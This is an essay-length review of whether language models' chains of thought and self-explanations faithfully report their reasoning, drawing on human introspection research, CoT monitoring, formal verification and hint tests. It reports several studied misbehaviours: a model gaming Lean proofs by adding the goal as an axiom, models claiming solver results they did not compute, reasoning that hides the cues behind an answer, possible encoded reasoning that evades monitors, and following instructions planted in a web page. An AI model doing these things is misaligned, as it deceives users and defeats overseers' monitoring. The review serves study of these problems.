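Nisbett and Bellows' observers never read the file, yet they gave much the same reasons as people who had. A language model has learned from vast amounts of text in which people explain their decisions. Like the observers, it can therefore give plausible reasons for almost any conclusion, including its own, without any information about how that conclusion was reached.

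Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, borrows a distinction between "lovely" explanations, which are simple and elegant, and "likely" ones, which are probably true. He argues that training favours lovely explanations because it teaches models to produce text that people find compelling. In his experiments, when models adjusted a compiler, the software that turns a programmer's code into machine instructions, their changes often worked even though their explanations were wrong, with a gap of 31 percentage points between success and correct explanation. When the models tuned the settings for training a machine-learning system, the gap was 30 points in the other direction: their explanations were often right but their changes failed. The explanations were coherent in both cases. These results come from only two tasks and concern explanations of how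 software behaves. A model could be wrong about why a setting speeds up a program and still report correctly why it chose that setting.

Ordinary training doesn't correct for this. Šekrst and Geld point out that developers judge a chain of thought by the answer it leads to, and that this objective doesn't require the model to describe itself accurately. Turpin and colleagues observed models acting on biased hints without mentioning them, and such training doesn't penalize the omission if the answer is right. But training that doesn't reward true accounts doesn't necessarily penalize them either, and when a model needs its written steps to reach the answer, rewarding the answer also rewards writing steps that the model uses.

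In a position paper from July 2026, *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues add that asking for an explanation can change the decision. They cite evidence that such requests affect how accurately models classify text. Suppose a user asks a model whether to sign a lease and gets a yes. She then starts over, asks for a recommendation with reasons, and gets a no. Even if the reasons describe the second decision perfectly, they can't explain the first. If she had instead asked why after getting the yes, her question couldn't have changed that answer, but the model would have composed its explanation afterward. People can be affected similarly. Šekrst and Geld cite a review of 94 studies in which simply thinking aloud had no detectable average effect on accuracy, while having to explain one's thinking was associated with changes in performance.

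Herrewijnen and colleagues also argue that a model generates its explanation in the same way as its answer, with no access to the internal process behind either. They add that models tend to agree with their users, which makes their explanations more convincing but not more faithful. They cite *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez and colleagues, among the works that warn that explanations in everyday language give a strong impression of transparency. Other studies they review found that people were often persuaded by a model's explanation even when its answer was wrong.

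They also doubt the tests that researchers use to measure faithfulness. A model can give different answers to the same question on different runs, or change its answer because someone removed a comma. So if an experimenter deletes a word and the answer changes, the word may still not have been a reason for the original answer. This weakens some of the evidence both for and against self-explanations, which is presumably why the paper calls them "questionably faithful" rather than false.

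Herrewijnen and colleagues still think that self-explanations can help people make decisions. A doctor, for example, could treat one as a set of arguments for and against a diagnosis and reach her own conclusion. But they also write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which is hard to reconcile with this use. If the doctor checks the arguments against the patient's test results, it's unclear why she needs to know whether they influenced the model's answer.

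### How far the comparison holds

The finding about observers applies well to models. If strangers can produce the same reasons as the person who made the choice, a fluent and sensible explanation is weak evidence of self-knowledge, whether it comes from a person or a model. Checking a model's explanation also requires an independent record. Johansson and colleagues could show that an explanation was false because they had seen which photograph the person pointed to, but a model's user usually has only the text.

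The causes of error in people apply less well to models. Nisbett and Wilson thought that delay was perhaps the main cause, because people forget what influenced them. They also suspected that people find it frightening to know no more about their own minds than an informed outsider would. A model still has the conversation available when it writes its explanation, and its errors can be explained without assuming that it is frightened. It can also draw on activations from earlier in the text, which may contain some of the relevant information, so it is too strong to say that its design gives it no access to its own processing. Experiments are needed to find out whether models use this information when they explain themselves. The same is true of people, and Morris and colleagues have found that people report accurately on some of their choices.

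Smith and Miller's objection is also easier to answer with a model. A student can name a detergent for the first time only once, but an experimenter can put the lease question to the same model 100 times with the phrase "dream come true" and 100 times without it. If the model recommends signing in 70 of the runs with the phrase and 40 of the runs without it, the experimenter can conclude that the phrase affects this particular model, without generalising from a group. The experimenter still can't tell which of the 70 recommendations depended on the phrase.

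The biggest difference between these experiments and a model's chain of thought is timing. Nisbett and Wilson and Johansson and colleagues all questioned people after they had answered, so their results bear most directly on models' self-explanations, which also tend to come afterwards. A chain of thought can help to produce the answer, as GPT-4's steps did in the multiplication problems that Fu and colleagues tested. The experiments with stockings and photographs included nothing similar. Sceptics need evidence from the model itself, on the task in question, to show that a chain of thought is a post hoc rationale.

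## The view that rationales report part of the reasoning

Timing matters for people's rationales too. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) objected that psychologists were lumping together the reasons people give afterwards and what they say while still working on a problem. On their theory, someone who thinks aloud puts the contents of her short-term memory into words, and her thinking depends on those contents. A similar argument applies to language models, whose written steps can serve as the memory itself. On this view, a rationale may be incomplete, but some of it helped to produce the conclusion, and we can say in advance which parts probably did.

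### Thinking aloud and answering "why?"

Ericsson and Simon start from a standard account of human memory. Short-term memory holds the few items, perhaps four, that a person is attending to. Long-term memory holds far more, but storing and retrieving information takes time. People can report only what is in short-term memory or can be retrieved from long-term memory.

Their example is multiplying 17 by 45 in one's head. At various moments, short-term memory might hold the 7, the carried 3, the intermediate product 315 and finally 765. Someone thinking aloud could mention any of these. But if she adds 3 and 4, the answer comes to her and she can't say how, because retrieving a familiar fact leaves only the result in short-term memory. With practice, longer procedures also leave only their results there, so an expert may have less to report than a beginner.

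Saying a thought that is already in words takes almost no effort. Describing a mental picture takes longer but shouldn't change how a person solves the problem. Asking people for reasons can change it, because unless they were already attending to their reasons, they have to work them out, which brings new thoughts into the task. Ericsson and Simon describe a study by Gagné and Smith in which people solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. Those who had to give a reason for every move found shorter solutions, probably because they planned more.

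The wording of a question also affects how much the answer is worth as evidence, because anyone can answer yes to "Did you use X as a subgoal?" without remembering anything. If a person mentions X unprompted while describing her steps, that is better evidence that she used it. Similarly, a user who asks a model "Did you allow for the road closure?" learns less than one who finds the closure in its calculations.

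A dispute about card sorting provides some of the best evidence for reports people give during a task (concurrent reports). Verplanck and Oskamp asked people to state the rule they were following as they sorted cards into two piles. When the experimenters rewarded correct placements, people placed about 72% of the cards correctly but stated a correct rule only 48% of the time, so the stated rules didn't seem to be guiding the sorting. Dulany and O'Connell replied that a guess is right half the time. If people knew where 43.6% of the cards went and guessed the rest, they would get 43.6 + 56.4/2 = 71.8% right, so the 72% and 48% figures hardly conflict. In Dulany and O'Connell's own version of the experiment, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

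This shows that what people said matched what they did, but not why they thought of one rule rather than another, which is closer to what Nisbett and Wilson asked about. Ericsson and Simon accept Nisbett and Wilson's results but attribute them to the questions participants were asked. Some had to explain why they behaved differently from people in another group, a comparison they had never made. Others had to say how they would have reacted to a story with a passage missing. Participants couldn't answer either question from memory, so they had to infer an answer.

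The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, because what Nisbett and Wilson called content is much the same as what Ericsson and Simon expect to find in short-term memory. Both would expect a shopper to miss the effect of a stocking's position, because she never attended to it. A study by Maier, which Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, is consistent with this. People who said the solution to a problem came to them in a single step didn't recall a hint the experimenter had given, while everyone who described more than one step recalled it.

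### Does talking change the thinking?

A report made during a task would be much less useful if making it changed the task. *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) is the review of 94 studies that Šekrst and Geld cite. The studies compared people who spoke while they worked with people who did the same tasks silently, with nearly 3,500 participants in total. For thinking aloud, the correlation between speaking and performance was −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero, and it remained so after adjusting for other factors, such as whether the task was mainly visual. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than the silent groups. Both kinds of speaking tended to slow people down.

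Thinking aloud can affect performance on particular tasks even when its average effect is near zero. *The validity of verbal protocols* (Russo, Johnson and Stephens, 1989) found that it changed accuracy on two of four tasks: simple addition and a choice between two gambles. Fox and Charness (2010) found that it improved older adults' scores on Raven's Matrices, an intelligence test made up of visual patterns.

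Godfroid and Spino (2015), in *Reconceptualizing Reactivity of Think-Alouds and Eye Tracking*, add that failing to find an effect doesn't prove there is none. They used equivalence tests, which check whether an effect is small enough to ignore. Learners of English who thought aloud understood short texts as well as silent readers did, but recognised slightly more of the made-up words in them. Thinking aloud usually seems harmless, but researchers can't assume that it is on every task. The review also measured people's performance rather than the accuracy of what they said, and thinking aloud could leave a person's reasoning unchanged while still giving a poor account of it.

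### Why a long problem has to pass through the text

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a model sometimes has to write out its reasoning. The group of about 40 researchers, many from the leading AI companies, wants automated monitors to read chains of thought and flag signs of misbehaviour. Their argument also matters to anyone else who reads a chain of thought.

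Nearly all leading language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers in which each layer works on the results of the layers below. The network passes information up the stack once for each token it produces, so the number of layers limits how many calculations it can do in a pass when each depends on the one before. It can also use activations from earlier tokens, but these don't raise the limit because they too only pass upwards. The network can return a result from the top of the stack to the bottom only by writing it down as tokens, which it reads in at the first layer on the next pass.

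Suppose a network has four layers and each can do one round of arithmetic. The problem is to start with 7 and then, ten times in a row, double the number and subtract 3. The first pass through the layers computes 11, 19, 35 and 67. The network will be wrong if it has to answer at that point, but if it can write "67" (treating each number as one token), the second pass starts from there and reaches 1,027, and the third reaches the answer, 4,099. Real networks have many more layers and do many computations at once in each, but a long enough chain of steps will still exceed what they can do in one pass.

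Whether a network needs to write out its steps depends on the shortest method it has learned, which may not be the method it writes out. In this problem, each round doubles the number's distance from 3. That distance starts at 4, so the answer after ten rounds is 3 + 4 × 2¹⁰ = 4,099. A network that had learned this shortcut might get the answer in one pass. If it then wrote out all ten rounds, it would not have used them to get the answer.

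Someone multiplying 17 by 45 aloud could have done it silently, because her speech only copies what is in her memory. A model solving a long problem uses its writing as memory, so it loses that memory if it has to work without writing. In this respect, the argument that rationales report part of the reasoning is stronger for models than for people.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish a model's need to think out loud from its propensity to do so. A model may write out its reasoning even on easy problems, where it doesn't need to, and this can be informative. They report that models have written "Let's hack" when exploiting a flaw, and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to" when following instructions planted in a web page. The second remark reveals an influence that a user would want to know about. But Korbak and colleagues say it's unclear how much of this openness comes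 from need, and openness that comes only from propensity could disappear.

"Chain of Thought Monitorability" concludes that current models have the "externalized reasoning property", meaning that on sufficiently difficult tasks a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and that people can by default understand what it writes. The need for working memory follows from the transformer's design, but the claim that people can understand the text is a generalisation about how models happen to behave.

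They also explain that this guarantees little. Even on a hard task, a model may write down only the harmless part of its reasoning and do the rest in its activations. Some dangerous actions may need little reasoning. Depending on how developers design and train them, future models may do more of their reasoning without text, or write text that people can't follow. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore proposes an easy way to track how legible chains of thought are and how much of the reasoning they cover.

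### When the text means something else to the model

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, accept that the written tokens carry the computation forward, but deny that the text therefore explains it. In their thought experiment, you are in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, your memory resets to what it was when you came in. In each interval, you can read the board and add one word. You would probably write results and leave out the calculations behind them. You might also use abbreviations that only you understand, so an onlooker could easily misread the board.

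They describe a model's work in the same way:

S₍ₖ₊₁₎ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

Here S₀ is the user's question, Sₖ is the text after k rounds, M is the network and ⊕ means adding the new token to the end. The network needs nothing from earlier rounds except the text, because it could recompute any earlier activations from it. Levy and colleagues call the text a state, meaning the information needed to continue, whereas a log would record what had already happened.

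Their example is the Catalan numbers, a sequence used in counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. To get the next number, a program multiplies the earlier ones in pairs and adds the products:

42 = (1 × 14) + (1 × 5) + (2 × 2) + (5 × 1) + (14 × 1).

The program needs the first five numbers to reach 42, but we wouldn't normally call "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" an explanation of how it computed 42. The list doesn't show the multiplication, and a different method could have produced the same list. A program could also work out two numbers at a time and write down only the second, so the list would omit some of the results too.

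The reader may also misunderstand the written reasoning. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that subtracts 10 from every number it reads and adds 10 to every number it writes. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, then subtract 10 from the last number and correctly report 42. The program depends on every number in the list, yet a reader who took them at face value would be wrong about all of them. They suggest that "I need to reconsider this approach" might likewise be code for something unrelated to reconsidering. They cite experiments in which models trained to write irrelevant reasoning still gave accurate answers.

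### What a reader can still rely on

The complaint about missing calculations mostly applies to a stronger claim than this view makes. Ericsson and Simon also expect people to report 315 without being able to say how they retrieved each product. If the toy network writes "67", the text correctly reports a result the network reached, even though it never mentions doubling. A partial report like this is still useful, because a reader who finds a mistake in the 67 has found one that the answer depends on.

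The possibility of a private code is more troubling. Korbak and colleagues reply that models learn from human text to use words much as people do. Levy and colleagues themselves similarly hypothesize that this training biases models towards reasoning with words in their ordinary sense. They add that an elaborate code might take extra computation. For example, the program that shifts its numbers by 10 has to convert them back and forth in every round.

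Codes are also easier to detect in some kinds of text than in others. Taken literally, the numbers 11, 11, 12, 15 and 24 should lead to 1,002 by the Catalan rule, so a reader who checked the arithmetic would notice that 52 was wrong. An undetectable code would have to read as a correct derivation while carrying a different message. Experimenters can also alter a step, for example by changing 67 to 68 in the ten-round problem. If the model then answers 4,163, which is what the remaining six rounds give, it has used 68 in the ordinary way. A remark about reconsidering is harder to test because no specific answer follows from it. The reply to Levy and colleagues is therefore stronger for intermediate results than for a model's comments on its own thinking.

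Even when a rationale means what it appears to mean, it may be hard to tell which steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured a step's importance by rerunning a model many times from just before and just after the step and counting how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup, but this remark changed nothing. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. This exposed a wrong sign and raised the probability of reaching its final, correct answer from about 52% to 94%. Capable models that tried to pick out the important steps from the text beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best achievable score.

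### What the view predicts

If the working-memory argument is right, written reasoning should be more faithful on hard problems, and on easy ones it should more often play no part in producing the answer. A problem is hard in this sense if it needs more dependent steps than a given model can do in one pass. A problem that looks long to a person may not be hard for that model, as GPT-4's nine-digit additions suggest. Du and colleagues' results on school and competition mathematics broadly fit this prediction. As models improve, they should also need to write less for the same problem, much as experts have fewer steps to report than beginners.

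In the shop lease example, a model has to do a series of sums, each using earlier results, to find out whether the takings will cover the rent, wages and loan payments over a year. If it writes them out, the figures probably contribute to its forecast. The recommendation is only a yes or no, however, and the phrase "dream come true" could still sway it. The user therefore has better reason to believe that the model used its written figures to make the forecast than that the forecast decided the recommendation. She also cannot conclude much from the model's failure to mention her enthusiasm. Ericsson and Simon similarly argue that people's reports can be reliable in what they contain and still leave things out.

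The view also predicts that concurrent reports, which people give during a task, will be better than retrospective ones, which they give afterwards. Russo and colleagues found substantial forgetting or fabrication in retrospective reports on all four of their tasks. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that people who spoke while making a decision said more and revealed more about the steps they took, although a longer report isn't necessarily more accurate.

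For models, a chain of thought has the advantage over a later self-explanation because only the chain of thought can have affected the answer, so the prediction doesn't depend on forgetting. Hao and colleagues' experiment with the Einstein lists fits this prediction.

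## The view that the argument should be checked, whatever produced it

A reader can check Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes without knowing how Euclid thought of it. The proof would be just as good if he had copied it from a friend. On the fourth view, people should treat a model's rationale the same way. They should trust it if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, and neither condition depends on what happened inside the model before it wrote the rationale.

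Someone who holds this view can accept almost everything the sceptics say. The kettle with the longest guarantee may be a sensible purchase even though the shopper picked it because it was near the till. Arguments from closed models can also be checked this way, even though nobody outside the company can read the models' thinking text.

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, connect this view to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's 1938 distinction between the context of discovery, in which someone comes up with a hypothesis, and the context of justification, in which people test it. They think that language models on their own only do the discovering. They describe a study in which GPT-based assistants suggested how a crime might have happened, and investigators found some of the suggestions new and worth exploring. Somebody still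 has to justify a hypothesis, whether a model or a detective proposed it.

People are poor at judging whether a conclusion follows when all they have is a persuasive paragraph. Several research groups have therefore built systems that use a program to check this, rather than relying on the reader's impression.

### Letting a program work out the answer

Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had a model translate each question into a program, for example in Python, and then had a computer run the program to get the answer. Suppose a shop takes £400 a day and opens 26 days a month. Stock costs half of the takings, and each month the owner pays £2,400 in rent, £1,900 in wages and £600 on a loan. A model asked what is left might write:

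```
takings     = 400 * 26
after_stock = takings * 0.5
costs       = 2400 + 1900 + 600
left        = after_stock - costs
```

The computer gets 10,400, then 5,200, then 4,900, and finally £300. Unlike GPT-4's written addition steps, these lines determine the answer. If the owner expects the road closure to cut her takings by a fifth, she can change 400 to 320, and the correction is sure to carry through to the answer, which becomes a loss of £740 a month.

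The method didn't reduce accuracy. With GPT-4 and Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, it achieved record accuracy on seven sets of test questions and scored at least 95% on six of them.

The program is a faithful account of how the computer got from the figures to £300, but not of how the model got from the question to the program. It leaves out tax, for instance, and doesn't show whether the model considered it. *Logic-LM* (2023), which applies the same approach to logic problems, guarantees faithful reasoning only "as long as the problem formulation is correct".

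Much of the later work tries to make the translation more reliable. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that a small mistranslation can ruin the result, and that a translation can lose information needed to solve the problem. A system called LINC translates each problem several times and takes the most common answer, which helps with occasional slips but not with a sentence the model mistranslates every time. *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (2025) uses several kinds of solver, which are programs that work out what follows from a set of formulas. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) relaxes the strict logic when a translation error breaks the chain, which presumably also weakens the guarantee. *FOL-Proof* (2026) uses a solver to test whether the model's formula is logically equivalent to one produced by a fixed set of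 rules.

### A valid proof of the wrong thing

In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested whether models exploit the fact that a proof can be valid even when the problem has been translated incorrectly. They gave 303 logic problems in English to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 and asked for proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The premises of each problem become axioms, which a Lean proof may use without proving them.

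When a model wrote the translation and the proof together, it usually reported failure rather than force a proof, even when the prompt included a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. When the researchers instead had the models finalize the translation before writing the proof, GPT-5 added its own axioms in 107 of 909 runs. Kim and colleagues examined 105 of these runs, and in 59 the added axiom was the conclusion GPT-5 was supposed to prove. Lean accepts such a proof because every statement follows from itself.

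Software can catch this by comparing the axioms before and after. DeepSeek-R1 almost never added axioms. Its errors were in the translation, and comparing axioms doesn't reveal those. On one problem about "a design by Max", it wrote a formula about designs that Max adores. This reading appeared in its thinking text, but the language model that Kim and colleagues used to look for mistranslations missed it.

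Even so, a proof with a suspicious axiom is easier to criticise than a suspicious paragraph, because the axiom is an assumption written on its own line, where a reader can object to it. In one run, GPT-5 added the conclusion as an axiom but then judged the axiom illegitimate and answered "uncertain". To spot a mistranslation, however, the reader has to understand both languages.

### Translating the proof back into English

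*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for people who can't read Lean. Its system checks proofs by students on a university linear algebra course, so here a person provides the rationale and the models translate it.

LeanSide first splits a proof into the smallest statements that move the argument forward. It distinguishes assertions, which need proof, from declarations such as "let v be a vector". Each assertion becomes a separate Lean lemma, a statement with a gap where its proof will go. A model tries to fill the gap and uses Lean's error messages to retry when it fails. If every lemma passes, the system tests whether together they prove the required result.

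Another model then translates each lemma back into English without seeing what the student wrote. A model that had the student's sentence could paraphrase it even if the Lean version meant something else. The student sees the original and the translation side by side and has to click "this is what I meant" or "not what I meant" for every step before submitting the proof.

Twenty-three students wrote 137 proofs in sessions with the researchers. Experts found that LeanSide had changed the meaning of 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 wrong ones, so it misrepresented wrong steps about ten times as often as correct ones. In 12 cases, a student had made a small error, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix (swap its rows and columns), and the resulting statement didn't run in Lean. The system revised the statement until it ran, which corrected the error without notifying the student.

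Students usually noticed such changes, agreeing with the experts on 83% of the unfaithful translations. In 11 rounds of revision, they found their own mistake because the English version didn't match what they had written. The changes they missed usually had a green mark beside them, because LeanSide had proved the altered claim. When the translation was faithful, the system accepted a wrong step only once, after misclassifying it as a fact the student was repeating. It wrongly rejected 40 of 1,020 correct steps.

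Of 87 rounds of revision, 52 led to progress, while in 25 the feedback didn't help, or the student got stuck or went in a wrong direction. The experts thought only 61 of 97 error messages about particular steps explained the mistake understandably. The others often failed because the error Lean reported concerned a detail far below the level at which the student was thinking. Guo and colleagues had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether the students would have done better or worse with an ordinary chatbot.

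One student read the comments in the Lean code and found that a step had passed trivially, because both sides of the equation were zero. The student had believed the step for a different reason, which Lean had not confirmed. A checkable argument gives anyone who follows it grounds for the conclusion, and a faithful argument describes how its author reached the conclusion. An argument can have either property without the other.

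### When the premises leave something out

A proof in linear algebra can state everything it needs because the definitions are agreed, but a contract usually can't. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) asked whether various statements followed from clauses in real non-disclosure agreements. In strict logic, a statement H follows from a clause P if P and not-H can't both be true, which the solver Z3 can test.

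The researchers first relabelled 400 examples by this standard. In 71 of them, the statement had originally been labelled as following, but strictly it followed only with an extra assumption. For example, one clause allows the recipient to use information only for the purpose the other party disclosed it for. To conclude that the recipient can't use it for purposes not stated in the agreement, a reader must assume that the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure.

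A solver that does not draw this conclusion is useful to someone who wants her assumptions made explicit, because it shows that one is missing. The solver can't determine whether she is entitled to make that assumption. Two annotators disagreed about 19% of the labels, mostly over whether a clause was enough to support a statement.

Wang and colleagues also gave the logical formulas to the language models and told them to run the solver and report the result. All five models scored higher than the real solver on the same formulas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 83.0% right, compared with the solver's 74.5%. But the models sometimes reported results that the solver didn't give, because they had not carried out the formal reasoning. Their better scores seem to have come partly from assumptions that weren't in the formulas. A model's statement that it has checked its argument formally is just another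 rationale, so the user needs to know that the solver actually ran.

### Weighing arguments on both sides

Young points out that the method of Lyu and colleagues doesn't extend to open-ended reasoning that nobody can feasibly translate into symbols. For example, no solver can prove that someone should sign a lease. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) describes a less demanding method. A model writes arguments for and against a claim and scores each from 0 to 1 for how convincing it is. A fixed formula then computes the strength of the claim, and the system calls the claim true if the result is above 0.5.

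The formula, called DF-QuAD, begins with the claim's base score v₀, its strength before anyone considers the arguments. It combines the strengths of all the supporters into one number, vₛ, and those of all the attackers into another, vₐ:

combined strength = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₙ)

With a single argument, this is just that argument's strength, and with none it is 0. The claim's final strength is

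- v₀ + (1 − v₀)(vₛ − vₐ) if the support is stronger,
- v₀ − v₀(vₐ − vₛ) if the attack is stronger,
- v₀ if they are equal.

Suppose the claim is "The shop will cover its costs next year", with a base score of 0.5. The supporting argument, with strength 0.8, is that the shop covered its costs last year. The opposing argument, with strength 0.6, is that a supermarket is opening nearby. The supporting argument is stronger by 0.2, so the claim's score rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and the system classifies it as true.

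The owner knows that the road closure makes last year's results a worse guide, so she lowers the supporting argument's score to 0.5. The attack is now stronger than the support by 0.1, so the claim's score becomes 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45 and the verdict changes to false. She could instead keep the supporting argument's original score and add the closure as an argument against it. If she gives the closure a strength of 0.5, the supporting argument falls to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and the claim to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. Premise governance can block an action when a premise fails, but this formula also recalculates the conclusion.

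Freedman and colleagues prove that raising the base score of an argument for a claim never lowers the claim's strength, and that raising the base score of an argument against it never increases that strength. In their example, a system wrongly rejected a true claim because an argument against it had a score of 0.9. A user who spotted the faulty reasoning in that argument lowered its score to 0.5, and the system then judged the claim true.

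This guarantee covers only the direction of the change, so the result may still not be sensible. If the model makes the point about the supermarket twice in different words, each with a strength of 0.6, the combined attack is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. That outweighs the supporter's 0.8, so the claim drops from 0.6 to 0.48 and the verdict changes without any new information. The formula can't detect the repetition, so a person has to notice it.

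The model also assigns the scores itself, and the formula can't detect whether the owner's phrase "dream come true" raised the supporting argument's score from 0.6 to 0.8. Freedman and colleagues' results suggest that unexplained judgements like this matter. In one version of their system, every claim started at a neutral 0.5, so the verdict depended only on the arguments. In another, the model also supplied the claim's base score. With one argument on each side, using the model's base score was more accurate in 21 of 22 comparisons. On medical claims, GPT-4o got 83% right with its own base score and 74% with the neutral one, compared with 85% using an ordinary chain of thought. The more accurate version therefore relies partly on an opinion about the claim that the model doesn't justify. The user can at least see and change that score.

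### A sound argument and the next case

Suppose the owner checks a model's argument for her first shop and finds it sound. The rent is low, plenty of people walk past, and the sums are right. She then lets the model choose ten more shops without checking its arguments. If her excitement about the first shop influenced the model, it may reject an equally good one that she describes flatly, or approve a worse one that she loves. The first argument was a good reason to sign the first lease, but she couldn't learn from it what influences the model's choices. Similarly, the principle GPT-5.2 gave in the swerving-car dilemma didn't predict its next choice.

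She would be safer keeping the four-line program and putting each new shop's figures into it, because the program treats every shop the same way. If she asks the model again, it writes a new program, which may leave out something the old one included. An argument graph has the same problem. The formula gives the same result for the same arguments and scores, but the model may write different arguments for the next shop.

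A defender of this view can reply that users should check every case, so they don't need to predict what the model will do. That works well for deductive arguments, since a valid argument with true premises has a true conclusion. It works less well for deciding whether to sign a lease, because every premise in the argument for signing can be true while a stronger argument against signing is missing. Finding the missing argument may take as much work as making the decision without the model. Someone who checks only a few cases and trusts the rest is relying on the process that produces the answers, so she has to know what influences it.

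## Whether models mention the things that changed their answers

Reading a model's rationale would be the easiest way to find out what influenced its answer. Researchers test whether this works by changing part of a question, seeing whether the answer changes, and then checking whether the rationale mentions the change.

### How the hint test works

The usual version, the hint test, uses multiple-choice questions. The experimenter asks the model each question and notes the answer, then asks again with a cue added, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. She keeps only the questions where the model switched to C, because the cue seems to have worked on those, and counts how many of the rationales for the new answers mention the professor. If 200 answers switched to the cued option and 50 of their rationales mention the cue, the rate is 25%.

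Some of those answers would have switched anyway, since a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. Chen and colleagues, who ran one of the best-known hint tests in 2025, estimate how many by looking at switches that the cue didn't suggest. Suppose each question has four options and the model also switched 40 times to one of the two remaining options. That is 20 switches per option, so chance probably accounts for about 20 of the 200 switches to the cued option too. The cue caused the other 180, and the corrected rate is 50/180, or about 28%. The general rule is to divide the raw rate by

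α = 1 − q / ((n − 2)p),

where n is the number of options, p is the share of answers that switch to the cued option and q is the share that switch to an uncued one. Here α = 1 − 40/(2 × 200) = 0.9, and 25%/0.9 gives the same 28%.

The rule assumes that chance switches spread evenly over the options. But a model that got a question wrong often gets it right when asked again, so chance switches favor the cued option when the cue points to the correct answer. Using cues that point to a wrong answer avoids most of this problem.

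The test also misses every case where a cue only strengthened an answer the model already favoured. If the model already favoured the lease before it read "dream come true", the phrase could have kept the rent from changing its answer, and the test would show no switch.

### From the first experiments to current models

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of experiment in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young, the cues included a pattern in the positions of the answers and suggestions credited to an authority. On a set of difficult questions called BIG-Bench Hard, the cues changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought rarely mentioned them. According to *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, an essay on this literature, the experiment rules out the simplest picture, in which the question affects the answer only through the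 written reasoning. The reasoning could still have had some effect, since the result would be the same if the question affected the answer both directly and through the reasoning.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues then used six kinds of cue to test models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Models that had been trained to exploit cues for reward mentioned the cue less than 2% of the time.

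*Lie to Me* (Young, March 2026) extended the test to 12 models that anyone can download. Young used 300 questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For each question, he picked one wrong answer at random and had every cue point to it. The cues changed 10,276 answers, and by his main measure the thinking text acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Bigger models acknowledged the cue only slightly more often than small ones, but within the DeepSeek and Qwen families the newer model did so more often than the older one.

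Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly double the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported. He gives three possible reasons: his cues were more explicit, the version of R1 he accessed online may have changed, and the two teams graded the texts differently. A percentage from a hint test therefore depends on the cues and the grader as well as the model. His figures also overstate how often an ordinary user would see a cue mentioned, since the models mentioned cues far less often in their answers than in their thinking texts.

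Hint tests work only on models that sometimes follow the hints. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the report released with the model in September 2025), Anthropic wrote that it had no viable dedicated test of faithfulness, because its recent models no longer regularly showed the behaviour that earlier tests relied on. But newer Claude models still follow wrong cues, though less often than the ones Chen and colleagues tested, so hint tests can still be used on them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models follow wrong cues fairly often and rarely mention them. However, outsiders can read only a summary of these models' thinking text, which may leave out a mention that the original contained.

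As models improve and fewer of their answers switch, the mention rates will become noisier, even if the test still works. If only 10 answers out of 500 switch, one extra mention raises the rate by 10 percentage points.

### What counts as a mention

Suppose the thinking text reads: "The professor suggests C. Let me work it out. The pressure falls, so the volume rises, so C." It mentions the professor but presents the physics as the reason. Whether this counts as disclosure depends on the grader.

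Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, ran three automatic graders on the same 10,276 texts. The first searched for telltale phrases, such as "the professor suggested", and found a mention of the cue in 74.4%. The second kept those matches and used a panel of three language models to vote on the rest, which raised the figure to 82.6%. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning depended on the cue and accepted 69.7%. The table shows the percentage of switched answers whose rationales the second and third graders accepted.

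| What the cue claims | Search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 97.3 | 53.9 |
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 68.6 | 35.5 |
| Tags attached to the question give this as the answer | 60.4 | 69.9 |
| The automatic marking system expects this answer | 80.6 | 77.7 |
| Someone broke into the answer key and found this | 88.4 | 79.4 |

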